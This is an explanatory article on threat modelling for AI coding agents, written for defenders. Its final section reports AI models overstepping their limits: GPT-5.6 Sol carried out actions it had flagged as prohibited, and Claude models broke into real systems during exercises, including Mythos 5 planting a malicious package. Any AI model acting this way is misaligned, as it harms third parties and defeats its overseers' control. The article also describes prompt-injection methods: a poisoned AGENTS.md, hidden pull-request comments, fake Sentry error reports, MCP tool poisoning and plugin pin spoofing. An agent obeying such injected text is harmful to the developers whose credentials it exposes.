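# Threat Modelling for AI Coding Agents: Attack Trees, Likelihood Ratings and Mitigation Mapping

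## What is a coding agent, and what does a threat model of one contain?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, calls tools and changes code over many steps. Examples are Claude Code, Codex, Devin and the Cursor editor's agent mode. Older coding assistants suggested a line or a function for a programmer to accept. An agent runs shell commands, installs packages, edits files and pushes the result to a shared repository, and many developers let it do so without confirming each action, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, an open community of security practitioners.

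Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could come to harm and deciding what to do about it. Engineers developed most of its methods in the 1990s and 2000s for conventional software, where a programmer decides beforehand what each component will do with its input. That assumption fails for a coding agent, because its next action depends on text it has just read, some of which strangers may have written.

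### The agent loop

An agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. A tool is any operation the harness offers, such as opening a file or running a command. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a login module.

The harness begins by assembling the context, which is everything the model will read. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the context contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on file permissions and network access, the current directory, and finally the developer's request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model answers with either a final message or a request for a tool. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) calls such a request a tool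 proposal and writes it (*t*, **a**), where *t* is the tool's name and **a** is its concrete arguments. Here *t* is the shell and **a** is the command that runs the login tests.

The proposed command has no effect on the machine until the harness runs it. The harness first checks the command against its permission rules and, in some configurations, asks the developer for approval. It then runs the command and appends the test output to the end of the context. The model reads the longer context and makes its next proposal, probably to open the source file that the error message points to. It then proposes an edit and another test run. Once the tests pass, the model writes a message that contains no tool request, and the harness returns control to the developer. A single request from the developer can take hundreds of tool calls.

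Text that enters the context tends to stay there. Codex begins each prompt with the previous one, so a sentence from the first test log is still in the model's input forty calls later. But when the conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may or may not preserve that sentence. This is called compaction.

The harness also carries out the model's proposals. Bouras and colleagues sort the resulting effects into reading files, writing files and executing commands. Execution is by far the broadest, because an unrestricted shell command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite the project's history or install packages, all with the user's privileges. Even a permitted command can do more than its name suggests. For example, running a test suite executes code from the repository, whatever the model proposes afterwards.

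### Where the agent runs

OpenAI uses one harness for Codex on a developer's computer, in an editor extension and in its cloud service. The loop is the same in all three, but the permissions around it can differ greatly.

An unrestricted agent on a laptop inherits the developer's login, so it can reach SSH keys (which open other servers), the settings of cloud command-line tools, and every other project on the disk. OWASP considers a hijacked agent in this setting as damaging as a compromised developer workstation. A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can touch, reduces this risk, but its coverage needs checking for each tool. For example, the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link an agent to outside tools and data, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their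 own limits.

A build pipeline is the set of servers that test, package and deploy a project whenever someone changes it. Agents in the pipeline review proposed changes (pull requests) or repair broken builds. They cannot read a developer's personal files, but they may hold the organisation's secrets, its deployment credentials and write access to the repository. They also start automatically, so in a public project, anyone who can submit a pull request can supply text that an agent will read without a person supervising it.

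In a vendor's cloud, the agent usually works on a copy of the repository inside a temporary machine. OWASP lists such short-lived workspaces among the ways to sandbox an agent. They keep the developer's keys and other projects out of the agent's reach unless someone uploads them. The agent still has access to the code, the credential that lets it send changes back, and any secrets and network connections the customer has configured. An agent with a cloud-hosted model sends code and context to the model's provider wherever the harness runs, so running the harness on a laptop does not keep the code private either.

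This means nobody can usefully rate the risk of "Codex" or "Claude Code" in general. A threat model covers one installation, with its particular tools, credentials and settings.

### Indirect prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that an attacker writes so that a model will act on it as an instruction. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, give a formal version. The context is a triple *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), *u* the user's message and *d* a set of data segments such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and web pages. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* purely as material to work on. The attacker adds some text *x*. In direct injection *x* goes into *u*; in indirect injection it goes into one of the segments of *d*. The attacker wants the *x* that maximises

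Pr[Judge(*R*, *O*) = true],

where *R* is the model's response, *O* is the attacker's objective, and Judge decides whether *R* achieves *O* against the operator's rules or the user's intent. The formula contains a probability because a model can respond differently to the same context on different runs. For coding agents the indirect form matters most, since the person typing the request is normally the one who stands to lose.

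Bouras and colleagues describe how this could happen in the login repair. A contributor plants a test file that prints an official-looking notice among the test results, stating that a signing key has changed and that the build will recover once someone replaces the key in a certain source file. The replacement key belongs to the attacker, who can forge login tokens as soon as the change lands. Each turn of the loop works as designed. The developer wants the tests run, the harness appends their output, and the model proposes an edit to an ordinary source file, as in any repair. A rule against reading secrets or contacting outside servers would not block any of these steps. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into using it.

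A language model cannot simply ignore instructions that turn up in data, because the system prompt, the request and the test log reach it as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Any part of that sequence can in principle influence the next action. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command, but a language model has no such separation between instructions and data.

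Vendors do mark the parts of the model's input. Codex gives each item a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending priority), and the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise assign no authority to tool outputs, web pages or descriptions of MCP tools. But these marks are themselves input to the model. Training makes the model more likely to respect them, but software does not enforce them. Banning the agent from acting on data would not work either, because it must act on data to be useful. An error message that reports a missing argument ought to change what the agent writes next, and a README that gives the correct test command ought to change what it runs. The planted notice differs from these in its author and purpose, which the agent cannot reliably identify from the text.

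Damianakis and Psounis report that, in controlled measurements, widely used models do not reliably separate instructions from data. Since late 2025, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly that defenders can contain prompt injection but not solve it. Exhaustive testing is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ strings of just 50 tokens.

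A threat model should therefore cover the case where the model proposes exactly what the attacker wants, and examine what the harness would do with that proposal. Bouras and colleagues explicitly treat every tool call as an untrusted request, because the model that produced it has read untrusted text. This does not imply that injections usually succeed, and models may well keep getting better at resisting them.

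### The steps of threat modelling

Threat modelling methods differ in their details, but most involve drawing the system, listing what is worth protecting and who or what might harm it, finding possible attacks, rating them, choosing controls, and checking the result.

The drawing is usually a data flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Since the early 2000s, threat modellers have also marked trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. For the login repair, the outside parties are the developer, the repository's other contributors and the model's provider. The harness and the shell are processes, and the repository and the developer's credential files are stores. OWASP's own diagram for coding agents draws the agent as a single box between the developer and the outside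 content. Drawing the model and the harness as separate boxes with a trust boundary between them seems better for finding attacks, because the tool proposals cross that boundary.

Such diagrams grow quickly. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) ran an automated scanner over a representative assistant with five tools and found 24 assets and 169 data flows.

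An asset is anything whose loss or corruption would matter. Security practice distinguishes three kinds of loss. Confidentiality fails when someone reads what they should not, integrity when someone changes what they should not, and availability when the asset is missing or out of order at the time people need it. The same asset can suffer all three, with very different consequences:

| Asset in the login repair | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
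|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and its history | An outsider reads unreleased code | A backdoor enters the product | Deleted branches halt work |
| Login signing key | A thief can forge tokens | A substituted key makes the attacker's tokens valid | Users cannot log in |
| Developer's SSH and cloud credentials | An attacker enters other systems | An added key gives an intruder lasting access | The developer loses access to servers |
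| Build configuration | Internal addresses and the names of secrets leak | Every later build runs the attacker's commands | Releases stop |

Threat sources are the people, groups or accidents that could cause such losses. In the login repair, they include an outside contributor, whoever controls a package the project depends on, and the operator of an MCP server. An accidental error by the agent also counts if it would delete the same branches.

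Once the team has identified the assets and sources, it looks for routes from the sources to the assets. It may write these as sentences or draw them as attack trees, diagrams that break a harmful outcome into the steps an attacker needs. The team then rates each route for likelihood (how probable it is that someone tries it and succeeds) and impact (how much damage it would do). Next, it chooses controls, which are measures that prevent, limit or detect a step. To counter the planted notice, a team might deny write access to whichever agent runs the tests, or require a second person to approve any change to the key file. Finally, the team checks whether every serious route has a control or a named person who has accepted the risk, and whether the controls work when tested.

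### Four catalogues of threats

A team that relies on imagination alone will miss things, so most teams work through at least one published list.

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, lists six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *ThreatForest* (2026) explains that some diagramming tools suggest stock STRIDE threats based on the type of each element and the trust boundaries that data flows cross, but leave the reasoning to the user.

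The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists the ten risks that its contributors consider most critical for AI agents of all kinds, along with mitigations. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Its entries include Agent Goal Hijack, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Unexpected Code Execution, and Memory & Context Poisoning, as worded on a reference page of the same name by FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry.

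MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues attacks on AI systems by tactic and technique. *OllamaDrama* (2026) explains that MITRE uses "tactic" for an objective, such as stealing credentials, and "technique" for a specific action that serves it. ATLAS also links techniques to mitigations, but *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) points out that these don't refer to any particular technology, so a team still has to specify what would count as evidence for each. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a move to monthly releases. Damianakis and Psounis used the August release, v2026.08, in early September. Newer releases have probably followed, so a threat model should record which one it used.

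MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sorts threats by where in an agent system they arise. Its seven layers are the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment infrastructure, observability, compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and tools. Leath and Huang argue that STRIDE describes what can go wrong at one component, while MAESTRO traces a threat across layers. They built MAESTRO into their own scanner, so they are not neutral, but the distinction matters for agents because the model's output determines at run time which boundaries the agent crosses.

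The categories in STRIDE, OWASP's list, ATLAS and MAESTRO do not match neatly. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 classification schemes for injection and related attacks and found that ATLAS and the OWASP lists divide the subject differently and share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. The planted notice about the signing key, for example, has a different label in each of the four. Under STRIDE it is tampering, followed by spoofing once the attacker forges a token. In OWASP's list it is a goal hijack, in ATLAS a prompt injection technique, and in MAESTRO a chain that starts at the model and ends in the agent's surroundings. All four labels are correct, but none records which permission the attacker needed at each step.

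## How can an attacker reach a coding agent?

An attacker can reach a coding agent through any text that enters its context and any code that its harness loads or runs. These openings make up the system's attack surface. A team can describe it by listing the agent's inputs and who can write each one, the agent's powers, and the trust boundaries.

A detailed public example is the threat model of Apache Magpie (2026), a framework that maintainers of open-source projects run inside Claude Code, Codex or another harness. Magpie consists of skills (instructions that the harness loads for a particular job) and tools (ordinary programs). An agent uses them to sort incoming security reports, review pull requests and help prepare releases, so much of what it reads comes from strangers. The project modelled only its security skills in May 2026 and later extended the threat model to everything it ships.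 In November, a member of its management committee checked each of eleven open questions against the code and then answered them on the record.

### Inputs

Magpie's input table has twelve classes. The "operator" is the person running the harness.

| Input | Who controls it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, with their headers and attachments | Any sender | Untrusted |
| Issues, pull requests, comments, code changes and security advisories | Any account with access | Untrusted, even on a private tracker |
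| Scanner reports and proof-of-concept code | The reporter or the scanner | Untrusted; the host never runs it |
| Web pages and archive pages | The page's owner | Untrusted |
| A repository that the operator opens but has not adopted | Whoever controls it | Untrusted |
| Output of other AI models | Their providers | Untrusted |
| Commands, paths and file contents that the agent produces | The language model | Untrusted by the enforcement software |
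| Project files that the sandbox lets the agent write | The language model | Untrusted by the enforcement software |
| Responses from GitHub, vulnerability registries and model services | The service | Genuine, but with untrusted content |
| Committed project configuration | The project's committers | Trusted |
| Personal configuration | The operator | Trusted |
| Lock files and snapshots of Magpie | The committers and Magpie's developers | Trusted after verification |

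Trust in this table depends on who can write the text, regardless of where it is stored. Outsiders cannot read a private issue tracker, but the reports in it contain outsiders' words, so Magpie's maintainers treat its contents as both secret and untrusted. An encrypted connection proves that a reply came from GitHub, but anyone with an account may have written the comment inside it. An email does not gain authority because its sender line names a committer. Magpie's test is whether the person is a collaborator on the tracker.

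The maintainers also distrust whatever the agent writes. An agent that has read a hostile email can put a hostile file into the project, and another program may later load that file with wider permissions. Magpie has had a bug of this type, in which its tracker software let git hooks (scripts that git runs automatically) execute outside the sandbox.

Magpie defines external content as anything the agent reads that did not enter the project through a reviewed pull request. This definition is easy to apply, but it relies heavily on the reviewers. In the login repair, the planted test file counts as external while its pull request is open. After the merge, it counts as the project's own, and the false notice it prints looks like any other test output. A patient attacker would therefore try to get something harmless-looking through review.

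An attacker could also use up the agent's budget with a flood of bogus reports, because none of Magpie's adapters limits how much external text it accepts. The maintainers accept this risk and leave the problem to whoever runs the mailing list.

### Powers

Hostile text can do damage only through actions the agent can take. Magpie's tools run git and GitHub's command-line program, make web requests to a documented set of hosts, and write to the project folder and a few other folders. The recommended sandbox and permission rules prevent the agent from reading credential files. Without these protections, it can read and write whatever the operator's login allows.

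Magpie's modes also give the agent different permissions, so the harm an attacker can do by planting a sentence in a security report depends on the mode. In Triage mode, the agent can read the public repository but not change it. The planted sentence might still get a real vulnerability marked as invalid. In Drafting mode, the agent can open a pull request once a person has reviewed the change. The same sentence might lead it to propose a patch that undoes an earlier security fix, and only one reviewer could stop that patch from reaching the product. Magpie deliberately has no mode that merges changes without a person.

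Many harnesses let the operator turn off confirmation prompts. Magpie's maintainers do not support this for skills that change anything, except for one internal development tool that must stay in its own sandbox. The threat model therefore describes an agent whose operator approves each change. No code detects when an operator has turned the prompts off, but doing so makes the system more powerful, and most of the ratings would need to be redone.

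Teams easily underestimate the risk of giving an agent network access. An agent that is allowed to contact github.com can also send data there, such as a stolen key in a comment or commit. A list of permitted hosts limits where the agent can send data, but it doesn't prevent leaks through the hosts on the list.

### Boundaries

Magpie's maintainers list nine trust boundaries, B1 to B9. B1 to B5 come from the May work on security skills, and B6 to B9 apply to every skill.

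| Boundary | Between | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Untrusted content and the skill | The agent follows text that it should only read |
| B2 | The skill and the private tracker | The agent reads or changes confidential reports unexpectedly |
| B3 | The private tracker and the public repository | Details of an unannounced vulnerability appear in public |
| B4 | The time before disclosure and the time after | The agent publishes too early |
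| B5 | The agent's machine and outside services | Secrets leave, or a tampered response comes in |
| B6 | The agent and the enforcement software | A harmful command gets past the checks |
| B7 | The distributor and the operator's machine | Altered code installs itself as an update |
| B8 | Configuration and the agent | A project's settings weaken a safety rule |
| B9 | Magpie and other model providers | Private text reaches a model without approval |

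An attack usually crosses more than one of these boundaries. The maintainers describe an email that asks the project to confirm receipt and include the full earlier thread. The email's text crosses B1 if the agent treats it as an instruction, and confidential material crosses B3 if the agent puts it in a reply. A defender can still stop this attack at B3 if the language model fails to stop it at B1.

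B3 also needs attention when there is no single report to steal. Some of Magpie's skills read the project's whole history of private security decisions and turn it into a public document about the project's security policy. A mistake in that process could reveal a pattern across many reports. It would be worse if an attacker manipulated the document, because the project relies on it to judge later reports.

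B4 is a boundary in time rather than between two parties. The details of a vulnerability are secret until the project publishes its advisory, and public from then on. An agent that reveals them before then causes a leak even if no attacker has broken in.

At B6, Magpie's hooks and gateways run outside the sandbox and decide whether a command runs and how far it can reach. The check at B8 is much weaker, although the two boundaries look similar on a diagram. A project may add rules to a skill but may not weaken the safety rules, and the language model, rather than code, interprets the additions and enforces that restriction. A team drawing its own boundaries should record which ones depend on software and which depend on the language model's reading of its instructions, since an injection can directly influence that reading.

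B9 exists because Magpie can get a second review of a code change from other companies' models. The maintainers control what goes into the prompt, but some reviewing programs can also open files outside the folder they receive. How to handle those programs remains an open question in the threat model.

### Eight threat sources

The May version lists five threat actors. A malicious reporter (P1) sends email to the security list but cannot read the tracker. A hostile public contributor (P2) reads everything the project publishes and looks for hints of unannounced vulnerabilities. A compromised dependency (P3) is a package that turns malicious and runs code on the operator's machine. A network attacker (P4) sits between that machine and services such as GitHub. A negligent insider (P5) means no harm, but pastes confidential text into a public place or loosens the sandbox.

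P6, the steered agent, is the language model when it has read hostile content and is trying to follow the instructions in it. The maintainers assume it can produce any command and write any file the sandbox permits. It can act outside the sandbox only through the enforcement software or with the operator's approval. The enforcement software does not distinguish an injected command from an honest mistake.

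P7 is a hostile repository that the operator clones or opens but has not adopted for Magpie. Its owner can commit any file, including files in the places where Magpie looks for configuration, but cannot change the operator's personal settings or the plugins already on the machine. Under Magpie's rule for this case, merely opening a repository must never install somebody else's code.

P8 is a compromised distribution source, which, unlike P7, the operator has already decided to trust. It may be a third-party collection of skills or Magpie's own main branch. The maintainers list their own branch because its settings currently require a change to pass automated checks but don't require a second person to approve it. People who install Magpie from a plugin marketplace receive whatever is on that branch, with no signature or hash to verify, so one bad change could reach all of them.

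The threat model excludes a malicious operator, a malicious harness or model provider, and anyone who can already run code under the operator's account outside the agent. These exclusions are reasonable for a volunteer project with no influence over any of them. A company that borrows the list should reconsider each exclusion, because it may have some influence over its vendors and staff.

### Six delivery routes

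Magpie's table sorts inputs by source. When looking for attacks, it also helps to ask what causes the agent to read the text, because that determines how long the attacker has to wait and whether the victim does anything unusual.

| Route | Who can write the input | What brings it to the agent | Nearest Magpie boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository files and rule files | Contributors, the owner, or anything that can save a file in the folder | Starting a session there | B1, or B8 for configuration |
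| Issues, pull requests and work items | Any account that can post | A request to review or sort them | B1 |
| Output of tools and monitoring services | Anyone who can cause a log entry | A request to investigate a fault | B1 |
| MCP tool descriptions | The server's operator | Connecting to the server | B7 |
| Skills and plugins | Whoever controls the plugin's repository | Installation or an update | B7 |
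| Setup steps | The repository's owner | A request to get the project running | B1, then B6 |

### Repository files and rule files

An agent reads source code, tests and documentation to do its task. Many harnesses also load a rule file, such as AGENTS.md, from the folder where the session starts. A rule file contains standing instructions, such as which test command to use or how to format code. An attacker who can write one doesn't have to disguise an instruction as data, because the file is meant to contain instructions.

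Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) documents a real attack of this type. The company found an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, where a coding agent was working. According to VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the 13-kilobyte file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end was an instruction to install a malicious package called function-color before starting on the user's task, presented as routine preparation. Forever Security's monitoring blocked the installation before the code ran, and the package has since disappeared from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Installing an npm package can run scripts with the user's permissions, so the attacker would probably have gained access to everything the customer could open.

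The researchers could not determine how the file reached the computer, but they showed separately that a web page can save such a file when someone visits it. Forever Security's executive summary puts these two findings side by side, so a quick reader could conclude that the company had caught a website planting the file. The summary also states that nobody has to click anything, which is true of the download, but someone still has to start an agent in the Downloads folder. That appears to be common, as about half of the company's customers do it, and Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there on their machines.

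The harness treats a Downloads folder like a repository. The same file in a cloned project would reach the agent without a browser, which is the situation Magpie's P7 describes.

### Issues, pull requests and work items

In a public project, almost anyone can write an issue or a pull request. In a company's private project, the writer is usually a colleague, a contractor or someone using a stolen account. This group is smaller, but its members often have access to one project and not the others.

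Manifold Security showed that hidden text in a pull request can reach a coding agent through Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article by the security vendor Secure.com, dates the publication of this finding to 21 July 2026. A pull request description in Azure DevOps can contain an HTML comment, which the web page does not display. Rankiteo's *Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Agents* explains that the programming interface still returns the comment. Microsoft's MCP server therefore passed it to the agent, which read text that the human reviewer could not see on the page.

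The attack begins when a developer asks an agent to review the change. The agent reads the hidden text and follows it. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the agent acts with the developer's own permissions, so it could approve the pull request, start pipelines and copy data out of restricted projects. The attacker doesn't need access to those projects, only the ability to write somewhere that the agent of a colleague with more access will read. The agent is a confused deputy, and the damage depends on the reviewer's access and hardly at all on the attacker's.

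This was a proof of concept. According to *Invisible Ink*, Microsoft already had a guardrail for such text, but it left one path uncovered. Gaps like this are easy to create because an MCP server may offer dozens of tools that return text written by other people, and a filter must cover every one of them.

### Output of tools and monitoring services

Strangers can often write to an error log, although developers think of it as something their own software produces. Sentry, a widely used monitoring service, collects error reports from websites and apps. To send them, a website needs a key called a DSN, which any visitor can read in the page's code.

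Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that uses this key, which the company calls agentjacking. The attacker sends Sentry a false error report. Muncaster's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (2026) explains that formatting makes part of the report look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer later asks an agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, finds what appears to be a recommended solution, and runs the attacker's package with the developer's privileges. The package can then read git credentials, the addresses of private repositories, and environment variables, which often contain cloud keys and GitHub tokens.

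Sentry documents the key as safe to publish because it only permits writing. This was sensible while people read the reports, since a stranger could do little more than fill the list with junk. Connecting an agent to the list let false reports reach the agent too, even though the key had not changed. A team that adds an MCP server should therefore check who can write to the service behind it, even if the service has been in use for years.

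Tenet Security demonstrated agentjacking partly on other organisations' live systems. It reports that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled testing, with confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* gives the figure as assistants at more than 100 companies, which counts companies rather than agents. Tenet also reports 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those with a usable public key, not known victims. These organisations are at risk from this attack only if their developers connect agents to Sentry.

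Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026 and published its findings six days later. Sentry added a content filter. SC Media describes a broader fix as difficult because the agent's tendency to act on untrusted output does not originate at Sentry. Tenet sells runtime protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that only runtime protection can catch the attack. Its explanation of why older security products miss the attack is still convincing. The agent installs a package at a developer's request, and developers install packages routinely.

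### MCP tool descriptions

An MCP server can put text into the context before any tool is called. When a harness connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The server's operator writes the descriptions, and the language model reads them even in sessions where it never uses the tools.

The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this danger in April 2025 and called it tool poisoning. In one experiment, a server offered a tool for adding numbers. The tool's description told the agent to read private files and pass their contents along as an extra argument, which sent them to the server's operator. The user saw the sum, but the interface did not show the full description.

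Approving a server at the first connection offers limited protection, because the server can change a tool's description later. Invariant Labs also showed this with a server that first offered a harmless trivia tool. On a later start, the server replaced the tool's description with instructions about a second, legitimate server that gave the agent access to WhatsApp. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker through the legitimate server. Both servers supplied text to the same context, so neither had to break into the other.

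An attacker can also change a configuration file entry after it has been approved. In August 2025, researchers at Check Point showed that the Cursor editor tracked approved MCP entries by name. A colleague with write access to a shared repository could get a harmless entry approved and then change its command, and Cursor would run the new command without requiring approval again. Like the experiments by Invariant Labs, this was a demonstration, and Cursor changed the behaviour before the researchers published.

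Magpie is also exposed through the two MCP servers it uses, one for mailing-list archives and one for data about Apache projects, because it takes the latest version of each instead of a fixed one. The maintainers say they offer no defence against a malicious MCP server that operators have added to their own settings.

### Skills and plugins

An attacker who writes a skill or plugin may not need an injection, because the harness loads its instructions as legitimate and any code in it runs with the user's permissions. Marketplaces review plugins for this reason, but an author can change the code after the review.

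The usual defence is pinning. A marketplace records the commit hash of the reviewed version, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code, and the agent should install only that snapshot. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned snapshot but did not verify that they had received it.

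*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the attack relies on an ambiguity in git. A branch, which is a named line of development, can have a name that looks like a commit hash. If the same string could mean a branch or a commit, git chooses the branch. Whoever controls the plugin's repository can therefore create a branch named after the pinned hash and put other code there. The agent installs that code but reports that it installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw, in which it fetched the correct commit but could then switch to a different one before writing the files. One line of code fixes the flaw by comparing the installed commit with the pinned hash and stopping if they differ.

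Only someone who controls the plugin's repository can use this route. Far fewer people can do that than can post an issue, but the victim has no chance to notice the attack. Having the plugin installed is enough to be exposed, even if it came from a trusted marketplace and was reviewed and pinned. Control of a repository can also pass to someone else. In earlier research, AIR counted 925 skills hijacked through repository takeovers, which affected 134,000 agents.

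Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code with version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex with version 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had declined to fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. Marketplaces can reduce the risk by accepting only code hosts that refuse branch names that look like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. AIR points out that this does not help with Gemini CLI's variant of the flaw.

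Researchers found Plugin4Shell as a vulnerability rather than catching an attack that used it. AIR runs its own vetted marketplace, so it has an interest in the subject. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, which seems inconsistent with its own earlier report on hijacked skills. However, the vendors' fixes leave little doubt that the flaw is real.

Magpie can be installed from a pinned git tag, and the installation is supposed to stop if the tag no longer points to the recorded commit. But no code enforces this check. The agent makes the comparison itself by following the setup skill's instructions, so the check would not stop P6, an agent already influenced by something it has read.

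Attackers can turn a software distribution source against its users, as one did in 2026. Pillar Security's *hackerbot claw adversarial agent targets top github repos* describes how the attacker obtained a powerful access token through a misconfigured build pipeline. Within 45 minutes, the attacker had made a popular repository private, deleted 97 of its releases and published a malicious VS Code extension on the OpenVSX marketplace. The extension was meant to use coding agents already on the victim's computer to collect sensitive information and send it out.

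Here, malware that is already running uses the agent as a tool. Magpie excludes attackers with code on the operator's machine, reasonably, because they can read the files anyway. That would put the final step out of scope. The agent may still be useful to these attackers because it can search a large project for secrets without their having to write a search program, and its activity resembles ordinary work.

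### Setup steps in a clean-looking repository

Developers often ask an agent to clone an unfamiliar project and get it running. The agent reads the instructions, installs the required software and tries to fix any errors. Few tasks lead an agent to run so many commands chosen by a stranger, and the developer has usually not read any of the code yet.

eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration of this route on Claude Code by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme. The repository appeared clean. The network security vendor Aviatrix traces the attack to the agent's trust in error messages: the agent acts on one and ends up opening a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's computer that lets the attacker type commands on it. From there the attacker has the developer's permissions and can look for credentials.

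The repository owner writes this input, but inspecting the files beforehand may not reveal it, because the text that steers the agent appears only when the setup runs.

Magpie's rule about hostile repositories only partly covers this case. The maintainers promise that opening a repository will not install an attacker's code, and that code outside the sandbox comes only from places the repository cannot write to. They make an exception for any command the operator approves to run outside the sandbox, which they regard as the operator's own act. A developer who is trying to get a new project working and has already approved several installation commands is quite likely to approve the next one.

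## Should the agent itself count as a source of harm?

Every route so far starts with someone who writes text or code for the agent to read, but a coding agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. Magpie's list of threat sources includes the agent only as P6, a model that is trying to follow hostile content. Whether a team should also list an agent that causes harm without an attacker depends on how often this happens and whether the controls against attackers already cover it.

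### Three causes of the same action

Suppose the agent repairing the login tests overwrites the signing key. An attacker may have steered it through the planted notice. It may instead have made an honest mistake, taking the key file for a leftover from an old test. Or it may have identified the file correctly and overwritten it anyway, because the tests needed a valid token, the agent had no permitted way to get one, and a key of its own would let it sign any number of them. This third case is overreach, meaning that the agent pursues its task by means nobody authorised.

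The command is the same in each case, so the cases can't be distinguished from a command log alone. Asking what would have stopped the agent is more useful. Without the notice, the steered agent would have left the key alone. A comment explaining the file's purpose would probably have stopped the mistaken agent. An overreaching agent may already have that information and go ahead anyway.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for such behaviour in its security exercises. It defines cheating as leaving the scope of the exercise or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. In an example reproduced by The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, which is hard to describe as a mistake.

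### Claude models in other people's systems

The most detailed evidence on overreach is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to retrieve hidden data from a target machine. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope. In each run, a single model worked for 10 to 34 hours without the usual safeguards against hacking.

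The incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic found the first three incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from testing and training, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case of similar severity. Incidents this serious therefore seem rare, but the scan does not give a rate for customers' coding sessions, which it did not cover.

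Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This behaviour looks closer to a reckless mistake.

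Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. It planted a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, for its target to install. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the vendor's live database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

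Anthropic tested this apparent belief by showing each tool output separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1%. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the plan, adding stronger evidence that the network was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it kept acting outside the sandbox in around 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

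So the distinction between mistake and overreach can be unclear. Mythos 5 stated a false belief, but it interpreted the evidence in whichever way let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says it cannot establish how genuine the stated belief was.

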